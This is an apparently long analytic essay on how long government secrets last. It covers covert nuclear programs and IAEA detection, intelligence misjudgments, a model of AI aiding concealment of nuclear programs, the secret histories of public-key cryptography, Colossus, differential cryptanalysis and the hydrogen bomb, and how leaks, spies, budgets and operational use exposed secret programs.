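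The IAEA has a poor record of detecting undeclared sites. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities while the IAEA was inspecting their declared ones, and the inspections did not reveal them. The IAEA also missed weapons research in Yugoslavia and suspicious purchases by South Korea. Its standard safeguards agreements, which date from the early 1970s, were not designed to find secret sites. The negotiators assumed that intelligence agencies would do that, and that few countries could build a complete nuclear industry on their own. They also doubted that governments would give inspectors the right to go almost anywhere.

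In response to Iraq's secret program, the IAEA drew up a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol. Countries that accept it must declare more of their nuclear work and let inspectors visit more locations at short notice. Baker finds no major failure under the protocol in about 25 years. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the protocol works, because almost no country has tried to cheat under it. The one known exception is Iran, where samples from three suspected sites contained uranium particles that the government struggled to explain. It is unclear how long Iran had hidden that work before the IAEA learned of it.

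Even with the protocol, inspectors rarely find a secret site on their own. The IAEA has investigated undeclared facilities in four countries. In Iran, North Korea and Syria it acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it relied on the special powers it received after the war. How long a secret plant stays hidden therefore depends largely on intelligence agencies, while inspectors mostly turn a suspicion into proof that other governments will accept.

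Intelligence agencies sometimes withhold what they know because sharing it can expose a source. In Syria's case, the IAEA received the intelligence only after Israel had destroyed the reactor.

### Knowing about a program and misjudging its progress

India's program was never really hidden. India had reactors and publicly discussed "peaceful" nuclear explosions, and several governments followed the program closely. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, a study of declassified American, British and West German assessments, shows how poorly governments could still assess it.

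In 1965 British intelligence overrated India, estimating that it could test a device within 12 to 18 months of deciding to. In 1969 it underrated India, predicting that the country would not develop a nuclear capability in the next five years. It also told ministers to expect at least six months' warning of an atmospheric test, and longer for a full-scale underground one. India restarted work on a device in 1972 and exploded it in May 1974, five years and four months after the five-year forecast. British intelligence gave no warning, though it had noted that India could probably conceal preparations for a simple demonstration, which is more or less what happened.

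The study finds that agencies tended to exaggerate when they expected a country to enter an arms race with a neighbor. Their assessments were more accurate when they paid attention to which treaties the country refused to sign. More information about a government's intentions did not in itself make assessments more accurate. India's government was undecided for much of the period, so there was often no settled intention for a spy to discover.

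Earlier studies found that American intelligence tended to overestimate foreign weapons programs but sometimes underestimated them. *Misunderestimation*, a 2006 conference paper, calls the American record uneven. North Korea's missile program is a recent example of an underestimate. According to a *New York Times* report discussed by Good Authority, officials told President Donald Trump that he would have at least four years to stop North Korea from developing a missile that could reach an American city. North Korea tested its first intercontinental missile in July 2017, six months after he took office.

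These errors include both missed programs and false alarms, so assuming the worst would not correct them. They also weaken "first suspicion" as a measure, because an agency that suspects many countries will seem to have caught every real program early.

### False alarms

Intelligence agencies can also wrongly conclude that a secret program exists, as most American agencies did before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In October 2002 they judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. They relied heavily on its purchase of aluminum tubes, which they took to be centrifuge parts. Experts at the Energy Department thought the tubes were for artillery rockets, and the State Department's analysts also dissented. In March 2003 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence of a revived program. The United States invaded that month. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended the program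 in 1991.

Analysts had missed Iraq's calutrons before 1991 and were determined not to miss anything again. Iraq had also deceived inspectors in the past and was still cooperating badly. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* adds that the Iraqi government was probably being vague on purpose to deter Iran. Iraq's behavior would normally have suggested a hidden program, but it no longer had one.

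An American claim that China secretly carried out a nuclear test may turn out to be another false alarm, or a real detection that nobody can prove. On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, said the test took place on 22 June 2020. *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges (Updated)* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that he accused China of "decoupling", which usually means exploding a device in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. China rejected the accusation.

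The organization that monitors the global test ban said that its sensors had detected no event consistent with a nuclear explosion on that date and that later analysis had not changed this finding. But its network is built to detect explosions of about 500 tons of TNT or more. DiNanno spoke of tests with planned yields in the hundreds of tons, so the network could have missed a muffled one. The lack of a signal is therefore weak evidence that China did not test. The public evidence for the American claim is also weak, because DiNanno gave no supporting data and two recent government reports on China and arms control had not mentioned a test. If the allegation is true, China kept the test from the public for five and a half years.

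Some ambiguous signals never get resolved. In September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash over the South Atlantic that resembled a nuclear explosion. Baker says the evidence is still mixed.

Work at Chinese weapons sites is easier to see but no easier to interpret. In early 2026, *The Jerusalem Post* reported that *The New York Times* had used satellite images to show that China has been expanding secret facilities in Sichuan province since about 2019. At Zitong, engineers have added bunkers and a complex full of pipes, which may be for testing the explosives that trigger a bomb. Pingtong has a refurbished main building with a 360-foot ventilation stack, and some experts think the site makes plutonium cores for warheads. Both sites date from Mao Zedong's time and have long been known. The new work went largely unreported for about seven years, although American agencies,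 which have better satellites, may have followed it from the start.

### Could AI make nuclear programs easier to hide?

Allison and Herzog argue that new technology could make secret weapons programs easier to hide. General-purpose AI models may soon supply some of the expertise that a program now needs from skilled staff, and 3D printing may let a country make centrifuge parts instead of buying them abroad. Programs would then involve fewer of the people and purchases that exposed earlier ones. AI can also help detect programs by searching satellite images and trade records. Allison and Herzog think detection is ahead of concealment today but will improve more slowly, because governments tend to upgrade it only after a crisis such as Iraq.

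They built a simple model to explore this. One score, P, represents a country's ability to evade detection and another, D, the world's ability to detect it. The balance between them is

RAI = P − D,

which they call the Relative Advantage Index. They start P at 20 and D at 50. A formula converts the balance into a probability of detection, which never falls below 10 percent. They then assume that a country somewhere starts a covert program about once every twenty years, multiply that rate by the chance of escaping detection, and add up the result over a decade.

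If AI progress is limited, the model gives a 16 percent chance of at least one undetected program within ten years. That chance rises to 33 percent if the technologies that help hiders double in capability every seven months, and to 76 percent if easier hiding also leads more countries to try. Large early investments in detection remove almost all the risk in the slow case. In the fastest case they barely help, and the authors recommend controlling the technology itself and working to reduce countries' reasons for wanting a bomb.

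Allison and Herzog rightly call their model a way to organize thinking, not a forecast. Its starting scores make detection almost certain today, yet Iraq's enrichment program lasted nine years and South Africa's weapons stayed unconfirmed for longer. In the model, hiders overtake detectors after about six years even when AI progress is limited, but this result follows from the growth rates Allison and Herzog chose. They check their rate of new programs against those uncovered since 1991, which leaves out any that nobody has found.

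The physical part of the argument is stronger. AI might help a country design a bomb or a centrifuge, but the country would still need tons of uranium and somewhere to process it. The paper treats this as a limit on how well a program can be hidden. It suggests that AI would mainly lengthen the early years of research and purchasing, which are already the hardest to detect, and would help less with hiding a plant once construction starts.

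## How long does a secret discovery last when others can make it too?

Buildings, purchases and insiders exposed most of the hidden nuclear programs. A secret that is only an idea involves few people and no industrial plant, so foreign intelligence agencies have much less to find. But outsiders can work out the same idea for themselves, and no amount of security can prevent this rediscovery.

The lead from a secret idea lasts until outsiders have the idea too. The public can take far longer to learn who had it first, because nothing forces the first discoverers to speak up once someone else has published.

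### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, used to scramble and unscramble the text. Anyone who intercepted the key could read the messages, so couriers delivered keys by hand. Science writer Simon Singh's *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography* describes banks sending vetted riders with padlocked briefcases, and the US government moving tons of keys around the world.

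Public-key cryptography removes the need for couriers to deliver secret keys. Singh compares it to a padlock. Bob keeps the only key and gives open padlocks to anyone who wants one. Alice snaps one shut on a box, and then only Bob can open it, even if an eavesdropper has an identical padlock. The mathematical version of the padlock is an operation that is easy to do but, as far as anyone knows, extremely hard to undo without a secret number. Internet banking and shopping depend on public-key cryptography.

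James Ellis was the first to think of public-key encryption, as far as the public record shows. He worked for the branch of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, that protected government communications. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, an internal account from 1987, Ellis wrote that everyone, including him, had assumed that secure messages required a shared secret, so there was "no incentive to look for something so clearly impossible". A 1944 Bell Telephone report changed his mind. It proposed that the person receiving a phone call add noise to the line and then subtract it, which he could do because he had made the noise. An eavesdropper would hear only noise. The callers needed no shared secret because the recipient took part in the scrambling.

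Ellis then took a few minutes in bed one night to prove that written messages could work in a similar way. He imagined three enormous lookup tables that anyone could own. The recipient picks a random number, looks it up in the first table and sends the result to the sender. The sender uses that result and the second table to scramble the message. The recipient unscrambles it with the third table and the original random number. An eavesdropper would have to work backward through the first table to find the random number, which is hopeless if the table is large and random enough.

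GCHQ circulated the proof internally in January 1970. Nobody could build tables that size, and Ellis knew too little number theory to find a practical substitute. Clifford Cocks, a young Cambridge mathematician, described a practical method in November 1973. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and openly sends the product, N. The sender raises the message to the power N, divides by N and sends the remainder. Only someone who knows the two primes can reverse this, and nobody has published a quick way to recover large primes from their product.

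Cocks's colleague Malcolm Williamson found a different scheme by January 1974, and later a simpler one that lets two people agree on a key while others listen. Suppose Alice and Bob publicly choose the numbers 2 and 11. Alice's secret number is 3, so she raises 2 to the power 3, divides by 11 and sends the remainder, 8. Bob's secret number is 4, so he raises 2 to the power 4, divides by 11 and sends the remainder, 5. Alice then raises 5 to the power 3, and Bob raises 8 to the power 4. When they divide their results by 11, both get a remainder of 4, which is their key. With numbers hundreds of digits long, an eavesdropper who saw both transmissions could not feasibly work out the key.

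### Reinvention in the open

Very few people outside government worked on cryptography. Some colleagues of Martin Hellman, a Stanford professor, thought the subject was "born classified", like atomic secrets, according to a 1997 *New York Times* article reprinted in UC Irvine's *ICS 54* (2000). In September 1974, Hellman met Whitfield Diffie, who had been driving around the country looking for people willing to discuss cryptography. When Diffie heard that a student named Ralph Merkle was trying to let strangers communicate securely, he argued that it couldn't be done, but he then went back to thinking about the problem.

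Diffie and Hellman presented the general concept at a conference in June 1976, without a working method. Patrick Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, written for the history center of the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes the agencies' reaction. In July Ellis wrote in a classified paper that Diffie and Hellman had little idea how to make the concept work. About a month later they found a method, essentially the same as Williamson's simpler one. An NSA official concluded in a memo of 15 October 1976 that the technique was no longer secret, and Diffie and Hellman published their method in November. In April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT described the RSA algorithm, which Ellis considered a variant of Cocks's.

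The British lead was about six and a half years for the idea and less than three and a half for Cocks's method. Williamson's lead on his simpler scheme is harder to measure, because he thought of it long before he wrote it up in August 1976. GCHQ seems to have gained little from being first. In December 1977 Ellis wrote that the technique was just starting to be considered for possible applications. According to Diffie, Ellis later told him, "You did much more with this than we did."

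GCHQ kept the work secret for another twenty years. It was about to announce it in 1987, but dropped the plan after Peter Wright, a retired intelligence officer, embarrassed the government with his memoir *Spycatcher*. Cocks announced the work at a conference on 18 December 1997, less than a month after Ellis died and almost 28 years after Ellis's proof. Singh thinks GCHQ had nothing to lose by announcing it in the mid-1980s, since the technique was publicly known by then. But Ellis described a custom of releasing such secrets only after someone had shown that keeping them brought no further benefit, so a release was easy to postpone.

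At least one outsider suspected the truth much earlier. In 1982 Diffie took Ellis to a pub in Cheltenham, where GCHQ is based, and asked how Ellis had invented the technique. Ellis replied, "that is what you did. Who said I did?" The British may not have been first either. In the 1990s an NSA employee told the historian David Kahn that "the guys who did this" did not want to be interviewed yet, which could mean that the NSA had its own inventors.

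### Colossus

Britain had already hidden one invention, Colossus, for even longer. British codebreakers used this electronic machine to read messages between Hitler's headquarters and his generals. The first one was operating in 1943, according to Brian Randell's *The COLOSSUS*. It had 1,500 vacuum tubes and read 5,000 characters a second from paper tape.

Colossus's technical lead was short. American engineers who knew nothing of it publicly unveiled ENIAC, a more general electronic computer, in February 1946. The British government nevertheless had most of its ten Colossus machines destroyed after the war. According to a passage quoted in *Did Turing collaborate on the Colossus?* in Communications of the ACM, the government dismantled the last two in about 1960 and burned the drawings.

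In the early 1970s, the computer scientist Randell asked Prime Minister Edward Heath to release information about Colossus. Heath refused because the operation "still has important current implications", according to the BBC's *The road to uncovering a wartime Colossus*. He may have meant that some countries still used cipher machines that worked on similar principles. After 1946, the valuable secret was that the British could break such ciphers, rather than how to build an electronic computer. Outsiders could not rediscover that secret just by thinking.

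Frederick Winterbotham's 1974 book *The Ultra Secret* revealed much of the wartime codebreaking. Williams (2018), in *The First Public Discussion of the Secret Colossus Project*, credits the publicity with prompting Randell to ask again about Colossus. The government released photographs of the machine in October 1975, after 32 years of official silence. By then historians had written the early history of computing mostly around other machines, including ENIAC.

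### Differential cryptanalysis

IBM had a much longer lead with differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers. Its engineers found the technique by 1974, while designing the cipher that the US government adopted in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). DES scrambles a message in sixteen rounds. Each round combines parts of the message with parts of the key and passes the result through eight lookup tables called S-boxes.

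The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and compares the results. The key affects both messages in the same way at the entrance to an S-box, so it cancels out of the comparison. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) gives an example from one S-box. For a particular input difference, there are 32 possible pairs of inputs. If these were spread evenly over the 16 conceivable output differences, each difference would come from two pairs, but one comes from eight and half never occur. By following such biases through many rounds, an attacker with enough messages can deduce parts of the key.

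Coppersmith was on the IBM team that chose the S-boxes to weaken this attack. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept its reasons secret, because explaining them would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers. Some outsiders suspected that IBM's silence hid a deliberate weakness in DES.

Open researchers rediscovered differential cryptanalysis in steps. Bert den Boer used some of the ideas in 1988 against FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. In 1989 Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened version of DES without explaining it. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and Shamir and Eli Biham soon followed with a series of papers. Coppersmith told them of IBM's earlier work shortly before their book, *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, went to press, and he published the design rules for DES in 1994. IBM and the NSA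 had kept their lead for about sixteen years and hidden their earlier discovery for about twenty.

IBM's precautions probably lengthened that lead. The best-known public cipher was also unusually resistant to the attack, so studying it gave little hint of how powerful the attack was. Biham and Shamir say a different cipher, FEAL, prompted the first version of their method.

### The hydrogen bomb

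In early 1951 Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller, working on American nuclear weapons, found a practical design for a hydrogen bomb. An earlier concept, the "Classical Super", relied on an atomic bomb to ignite hydrogen fuel without first compressing it. Ulam proposed compressing the fuel, and Teller proposed doing it with the atomic bomb's radiation instead of its shock wave, according to Physics Today's *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*. In this staged design, one bomb sets off a separate one. The first full test, code-named Mike, took place in November 1952 and released as much energy as more than 10 million tons of TNT.

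The Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some fusion fuel in August 1953, but the design could not be made much more powerful. *The Soviet Response*, on the website atomicarchive.com, says that Andrei Sakharov's team thought of radiation compression shortly after Bravo, a large American test in March 1954. The Soviets tested a staged bomb on 22 November 1955. The United States was about three years ahead in both the idea and the test.

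Historians disagree about whether the Soviets made this discovery independently. In 1990 Daniel Hirsch and William Mathews argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that Mike's fallout may have revealed the secret. Fusion in compressed fuel produces such an intense burst of neutrons that nearby uranium nuclei can absorb many at once, forming unusual heavy isotopes that chemists can find in the debris. They pointed out that Britain had learned the key to the design from debris of the 1955 Soviet test, supplied by the United States. Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos, thought the Soviets could have done the same. His successor, Carson Mark, doubted it, according to Time's *The Master Spy Who Failed*.

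The historian David Holloway rejected the fallout theory in a lecture reported by the Harvard Gazette (2009). He found the case for independent Soviet work persuasive, thought Klaus Fuchs's espionage in the 1940s might have helped inspire the idea, and saw no real evidence for another spy. The dates support him on the 1952 Mike test, because the Soviets would probably not have kept developing their older design until 1954 if they had detected compression in its debris. The dates don't rule out that Bravo's debris, or just the size of the explosion, gave the Soviets a hint.

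It is harder to tell whether Fuchs's information helped the Soviets. Bethe argued that it was irrelevant or misleading because it concerned the Classical Super. Teller replied that the Classical Super and the later design were not so far apart, and that Fuchs had worked on an early scheme that used a form of radiation compression. Sakharov said he was not sure where the Soviet idea came from but thought it was independent.

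### The Progressive case

The public did not learn the staged design for 28 years. In early 1979 the American political magazine *The Progressive* prepared to publish an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer and anti-nuclear campaigner who had pieced the idea together from open sources and interviews. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, arguing that the article would help other countries build the bomb. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Judge Robert Warren (1979) temporarily barred publication on 9 March and granted a longer injunction later that month.

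The lawsuit revealed that Morland was broadly right. One affidavit reprinted in *The United States vs. The Progressive* said that some of his lines described "very qualitatively the Teller-Ulam idea". While the case was pending, others published the relevant details. The government dropped the case, and The Progressive printed the article in November 1979.

### Why some rediscoveries took longer

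| Secret idea | First discovery | Independent discovery | Lead in years | First discoverer made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic computing machine (Colossus) | 1943 | ENIAC shown February 1946 | 2 to 3 | October 1975 |
| Staged hydrogen bomb | Early 1951 | Soviet Union, spring 1954 | About 3 | No long secret, since the Mike test soon became known |
| Public-key concept | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6.4 | December 1997 |
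| Cocks's method (RSA) | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3.4 | December 1997 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974 | 1990 | About 16 | 1993–1994 |

Knowing that a problem can be solved makes others more likely to attempt it. Soviet physicists learned from the Mike test that a far more powerful bomb was possible, and Morland knew that the design he was looking for worked. But nobody outside IBM and the intelligence agencies knew that a general attack on ciphers existed.

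How long a secret discovery lasts also depends on how many capable people work on the problem. GCHQ took almost four years to get from Ellis's proof to Cocks's method, yet Singh says Cocks needed less than an hour once he heard about the problem. Most of the delay was probably the time before the right person heard about it. After Diffie and Hellman published the concept, any mathematician could work on it, and the MIT group had RSA within ten months. The academic field that grew around their work probably also hastened the rediscovery of differential cryptanalysis.

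The cost of a discovery limits who can try to make it. Diffie and Hellman needed little more than time and paper, whereas only a government that already had atomic bombs could test a staged hydrogen bomb. High cost protects a secret less from rival governments, which can pay, than from everyone else. It can still slow a government down. France did not test a staged bomb until 1968, sixteen years after the American Mike test.

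The leads in the table may understate or overstate how long other secrets last. The table omits ideas that nobody outside has rediscovered and ideas whose first discoverers have never come forward, which makes leads look shorter than they are. But the three cryptographic leads are measured only to the first open publication. If Soviet codebreakers found differential cryptanalysis in the 1980s and also kept it secret, the American lead over the rival that mattered most was shorter than sixteen years.

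## What brought the secrets out?

How a secret came out matters as well as when. When Diffie and Hellman published their method in 1976, GCHQ lost its advantage, but Ellis's earlier discovery there stayed secret. A crash or shoot-down, by contrast, shows everyone that a machine exists but teaches few people how to build one.

### Operational use and accidents

On 2 May 2011, Navy SEALs raided Osama bin Laden's compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, arriving in two modified Black Hawk helicopters that were quieter than the ordinary model and harder to pick up on radar. According to CBS News' *Stealth helicopter revealed by bin Laden raid*, one lost lift at the compound, and the pilot nudged it forward into a controlled crash that tore off the tail. The SEALs blew up as much of the helicopter as they could but had to leave the tail.

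Photographs of the wreck spread quickly. The next day, The Aviationist's *The mysterious helicopter involved in the Osama Bin Laden raid* (2011) pointed out that the tail did not look like any Black Hawk's, and that a cover over its rotor might be there for stealth, armor or noise reduction. Sweetman, the journalist who later reported on the RQ-180, said the helicopter's biggest secret was that it existed, in an Associated Press article carried by HeraldNet, *Secret stealth choppers played key role in bin Laden raid*. He thought there had been a high risk of exposing it "the minute you used it". A defense analyst and former SEAL told the AP he had never heard of it.

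The crash immediately revealed that the helicopter existed, but only part of its design. Photographs showed extra blades on the tail rotor, but Dillow, writing in *Discover*, thought the public might not learn for years, if ever, how the Army had muffled the main rotor. Pakistan later returned the tail. Newspapers reported that Chinese engineers had been allowed to examine it first, which Pakistan denied. The program's start date isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how long it had been hidden.

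Governments know that using a weapon can expose it, which is why Weinberger hesitated to send the F-117 to Libya. They can't avoid this risk with reconnaissance aircraft, which have to fly to be useful. The Soviets tracked the U-2 on its first flights over their territory.

Accidents at home have damaged secrecy less. The Air Force controlled the sites of both F-117 crashes, so neither forced an admission. The Soviet government could not hide the deaths in Sverdlovsk, so it gave a false explanation for them. By contrast, the Abbottabad wreck lay in a town in another country, where anyone could photograph it.

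### Money

Congress votes on the Pentagon's funds every year, so even a secret program needs its own budget line or money hidden in another budget. According to training material quoted by The War Zone, 75 to 80 percent of the Pentagon's secret "special access programs" develop or purchase equipment.

The best-known slip came in February 1985, when the Pentagon included an Air Force aircraft called "Aurora" in its unclassified procurement list (Wilson, 1985, *Pentagon Seeks Billions For 'Classified' Plane*, *Washington Post*). The aircraft had no money that year, but the Pentagon wanted $80 million for it in fiscal 1986 and $2.27 billion in fiscal 1987. When reminded that the Pentagon had published the name itself, an Air Force spokesman said his orders were still to say only that the program was classified.

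Aurora was listed just after the TR-1, a version of the U-2, so many outsiders guessed that it was a very fast spy plane to replace the SR-71, as the web page *Aurora Strategic Reconnaissance* explains. Pentagon sources told Wilson that it might be connected with the stealth bomber. Ben Rich of Lockheed later wrote that the name had covered money for the bomber competition. That competition ended in 1981, so his account doesn't quite fit a budget for 1987. But a link to the bomber is still more likely than a spy plane, since nobody has produced good evidence for such a plane in forty years. The budget line showed that the Air Force was about to spend a great deal on something, but it misled most readers about what that was.

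A program's own financial records can also expose it. The Army's Yellow Fruit operation had a convincing cover, in which its director appeared to have retired to start a consulting firm. But a 1983 audit of its accounts led to an FBI investigation and several courts-martial.

Congress pressed for information about the B-2. Collier (2026), in *What America Learned About Democracy When It Gained Stealth*, writes that only eight members knew about the stealth programs at first. Senator John Glenn warned Weinberger that hiding the bomber's cost was "eroding congressional support for the program". In 1986 Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, and its senior Republican, Bill Dickinson, asked for the program's "most basic numbers". Weinberger released some of them, partly because he expected that he would eventually have to.

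Congress then passed a law in December 1987 requiring the Pentagon to report on all its special access programs. Under the U.S. Code's *Special access programs*, the Secretary of Defense must send the defense committees a yearly report with the total amount requested, a short description of each program and its main milestones. According to the website PolicyRisk, no new program may start until 30 days after the committees have been notified. The secretary can leave out details that would harm national security if he gives them to the chair and ranking member of each committee, so about as few members of Congress are still told about the most sensitive programs as were told about stealth.

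These reports go to Congress, not the public. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported in December that 132 B-2s would cost $68.1 billion, presumably in unadjusted dollars, but the Air Force still classified the yearly requests and the production schedule. Yearly figures would probably have let a rival estimate how fast Northrop could build the aircraft.

The largest budget disclosure was a leak by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. On 29 August 2013 the *Washington Post* published parts of that year's $52.6 billion intelligence budget, which he had given to the newspaper. Since 2007 the government had released only the total. The document showed what each agency received, including $14.7 billion for the CIA, and some of the agencies' goals and failures. The newspaper withheld other details after talking to officials. Because a budget summary covers many programs, one person with a copy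 can expose all of them, but the summary reveals very little about how any of them works.

### Spies and defectors

A spy can hand over design and capability secrets without the public or the program's owner noticing. The best statistics on this come from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which the Pentagon set up in 1986 after discovering that John Walker, a Navy radioman, had spied for about twenty years. PERSEREC keeps a database of Americans who have committed espionage-related crimes since 1947, which contained 117 people in 1992. *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig 2008) counted 173, and *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig 2017) counted 209.

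| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Caught before passing anything | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| Spied for less than a year | 20% | 13% | 21% |
| Spied for one to five years | 34% | 22% | 33% |
| Spied for five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |
| Money the only or main motive | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Loyalty to another country or cause the only or main motive | 22% | 18% | 35% |
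| Disgruntlement the only or main motive | 17% | 7% | 15% |

The fall in long spying careers, which Herbig calls "heartening" for counterespionage, is smaller than it looks. Much of the fall in the 1980s came from the FBI and others catching more would-be spies, many of them young enlisted men trying to make money, before they passed anything. Among those who did pass information, 40 percent of the first group spied for five years or more, compared with 42 percent of the second and 25 percent of the third. The drop to 25 percent is partly an artifact of the data, because someone who began in 2012 could not have spied for five years by 2015, and anyone still undetected is missing.

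Across the three groups, 155 people passed information. Three quarters of them did so for at least a year, and more than a third for at least five years. These figures count only the time spent spying, and a spy who stops can go uncaught for longer. The database also leaves out Hall, who began spying before 1947, and Fuchs, who was not American.

Governments can't prevent all of this by guarding against foreign recruiters, since 59 percent of the most recent group volunteered. Clearance checks would also miss some people, because 44 percent held no current clearance. Some of those without one relied on accomplices, theft or memory, and others had kept documents from an old job. Jeffrey Charlton, an engineer unhappy with his retirement terms, left Lockheed in 1989 with classified papers on Navy stealth and anti-submarine programs. He later tried to sell them for $100,000 to what turned out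 to be the FBI.

Surveillance and tips make up about three fifths of the known ways investigators caught these people, though Herbig warns that the authorities often hide or alter such details. Sometimes one case leads to another. In 2007 the FBI was investigating a California engineer who had spied for China for decades, and found the name of Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman, in the engineer's address book. Agents who followed Kuo saw him paying Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, for classified material about Taiwan. Bergersen believed the material was going to the Taiwanese, but Kuo was sending it to China.

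The FBI still catches some people on their first attempt to pass secrets. It set up a dead drop, a hiding place for passing documents, to catch Nathan Laatsch, an intelligence agency employee who had offered classified information to a foreign government (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence agency employee pleads guilty to trying to share classified info*).

Defectors did more than spies to expose the hidden programs of America's rivals. Pasechnik could explain how all of Biopreparat was organized, which satellite images could not show. There are no comparable statistics on defectors.

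### Leaks to the press

A press leak usually reveals that a program exists, often with the details wrong, as in the first Azorian story. It reaches the public and rival governments at the same time.

American intelligence agencies notify the Justice Department of suspected leaks in "crimes reports". *“Crimes Reports” and the Leak Referral Process* (Aftergood, 2012) found that they filed about 50 a year on media leaks in the late 1990s and asked for an investigation in only 20 to 25 of them. From 2005 to 2009 they referred 183 leaks. The FBI opened 26 investigations and identified 14 suspects. None of the 85 leak investigations the FBI opened and closed between September 2001 and February 2008 led to a prosecution. George Tenet told senators in 1997 that the CIA reported leaks every week and was "never successful in litigating one".

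The government has reasons not to pursue leaks. Before opening a case, the Justice Department asks the agency whose information leaked eleven questions, including whether the published information is true and whether the agency could declassify it for a trial. POGO's *CIA Drove Spike in Media Leak Investigation Requests Under Trump* notes that an investigation can therefore confirm the story, and a trial can reveal more.

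Leak referrals rose sharply in Donald Trump's first term. Euronews (2019) reported 18 in 2015 and 37 in 2016, and there were 120 in 2017. The average from 2009 to 2016 was 39 a year, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2019). The Intercept (2021) counted at least 334 over Trump's whole term. But the number of referrals depends on how keen officials are to report leaks as well as on how many leaks occur. The CIA sent 75 of the 2017 referrals, and POGO found that most of those concerned leaks from Barack Obama's presidency. David Laufman, a former Justice Department official, said more of the referrals in that period were too weak to investigate. POGO could link some of the referrals to four prosecutions.

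Electronic records now make leakers easier to identify. In January 2026 prosecutors charged Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a contractor, with sending classified information to a *Washington Post* reporter from late October 2025 to early January. *Justice Department charges ex-government contractor with leaking to Washington Post reporter* (Cole, Polantz and Voytek, 2026) also reports that the FBI seized the reporter's devices. If the charges are right, investigators caught Perez-Lugones within about three months, which is very fast by earlier standards. In October the FBI arrested another contractor, Ian Brinksman. *US accuses government contractor of leaking classified info to girlfriend's Substack* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that the FBI's evidence included database access logs and badge records.

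The prospect of a quick arrest may deter some people from leaking, but an arrest can't make published information secret again. Computers also let one insider copy far more than Daniel Ellsberg could when he photocopied the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

### Foreign detection and rediscovery

Radar and cameras mostly reveal that something exists, as they did with the U-2, Dimona and Al Kibar. Air samples can reveal more about a bomb's design, but the Americans did not learn from the fallout of the 1949 Soviet test that spies had supplied the design.

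Rediscovery, by contrast, exposes the design first and the earlier secret work last. This is the worst outcome for a government that wants an advantage.

### Why governments admit to secret programs

Governments are most open about practical reasons for disclosure. The Pentagon said it acknowledged the F-117 so that the aircraft could train and operate with other units. Cost can also force an admission, as it did with the B-2's price.

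Deterrence also requires some openness, because a weapon cannot deter a rival that has never heard of it. When the Air Force unveiled the B-21 in December 2022, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin presented it as a deterrent. But a rival only needs to know that a weapon exists and roughly what it can do, so the design can stay secret for decades. The case for openness is also weak for weapons that depend on surprise, as the F-117 did.

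Governments sometimes reveal a secret program because they expect it to be exposed. Iran did this with Fordow, and it was part of why Defense Secretary Harold Brown disclosed stealth. But officials' stated reasons are not always the main ones. Brown also wanted to save the stealth bomber from its rival, the B-1. The Air Force said it released Bird of Prey because the aircraft's techniques had become standard practice, and this is easier to believe because the Air Force had little to gain.

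### First causes and final causes

The table classifies the stealth helicopter and 32 programs and discoveries from the earlier sections, 33 cases in all. The first cause is whatever first gave a rival or the public real information or, for a rediscovery, the same idea. The final cause is whatever led the responsible government to admit the program or, if it has not admitted it, whatever gave outsiders their best evidence. Years are counted from the start dates in the earlier sections.

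| Case | First cause | Years | Final cause | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azorian | Press leak | 5.6 | Acknowledgement | 23.4 |
| Yellow Fruit | Audit | 3 at most | Courts-martial | Unknown |
| Have Blue | Acknowledgement of stealth technology | About 6 | Magazine account | 16 at most |
| F-117 | Press leak | 6.7 at most | Acknowledgement | 9.9 |
| B-2 | Acknowledgement | About 3 | Same event | About 3 |
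| Tacit Blue | Acknowledgement | About 18 | Same event | About 18 |
| Sea Shadow | Acknowledgement | Unknown | Same event | Unknown |
| Bird of Prey | Acknowledgement | About 10 | Same event | About 10 |
| RQ-170 | Operational use | Unknown | Acknowledgement | Unknown |
| RQ-180 | Press leak | Unknown | None yet | More than 10 |
| Stealth helicopter | Operational use, with a crash | Unknown | Same event | Unknown |
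| U-2 | Foreign radar | 1.6 | Operational use, with a shoot-down | 5.5 |
| A-12 | Acknowledgement of a sister aircraft | 4 to 5 | Acknowledgement | 48 at most |
| CORONA | Foreign analysis of press reports | 1.7 | Acknowledgement | About 37 |
| GAMBIT | Not established | Unknown | Acknowledgement | About 51 |
| HEXAGON | Not established | Unknown | Acknowledgement | At least 40 |
| JUMPSEAT | Not established | Unknown | Acknowledgement | At least 54 |
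| KH-11 | Espionage | Less than 2 | Acknowledgement of its capability | 10.5 |
| NRO | Press leak | 9.4 | Acknowledgement | 31.0 |
| Manhattan Project | Espionage | Before the start | Operational use | 3.4 |
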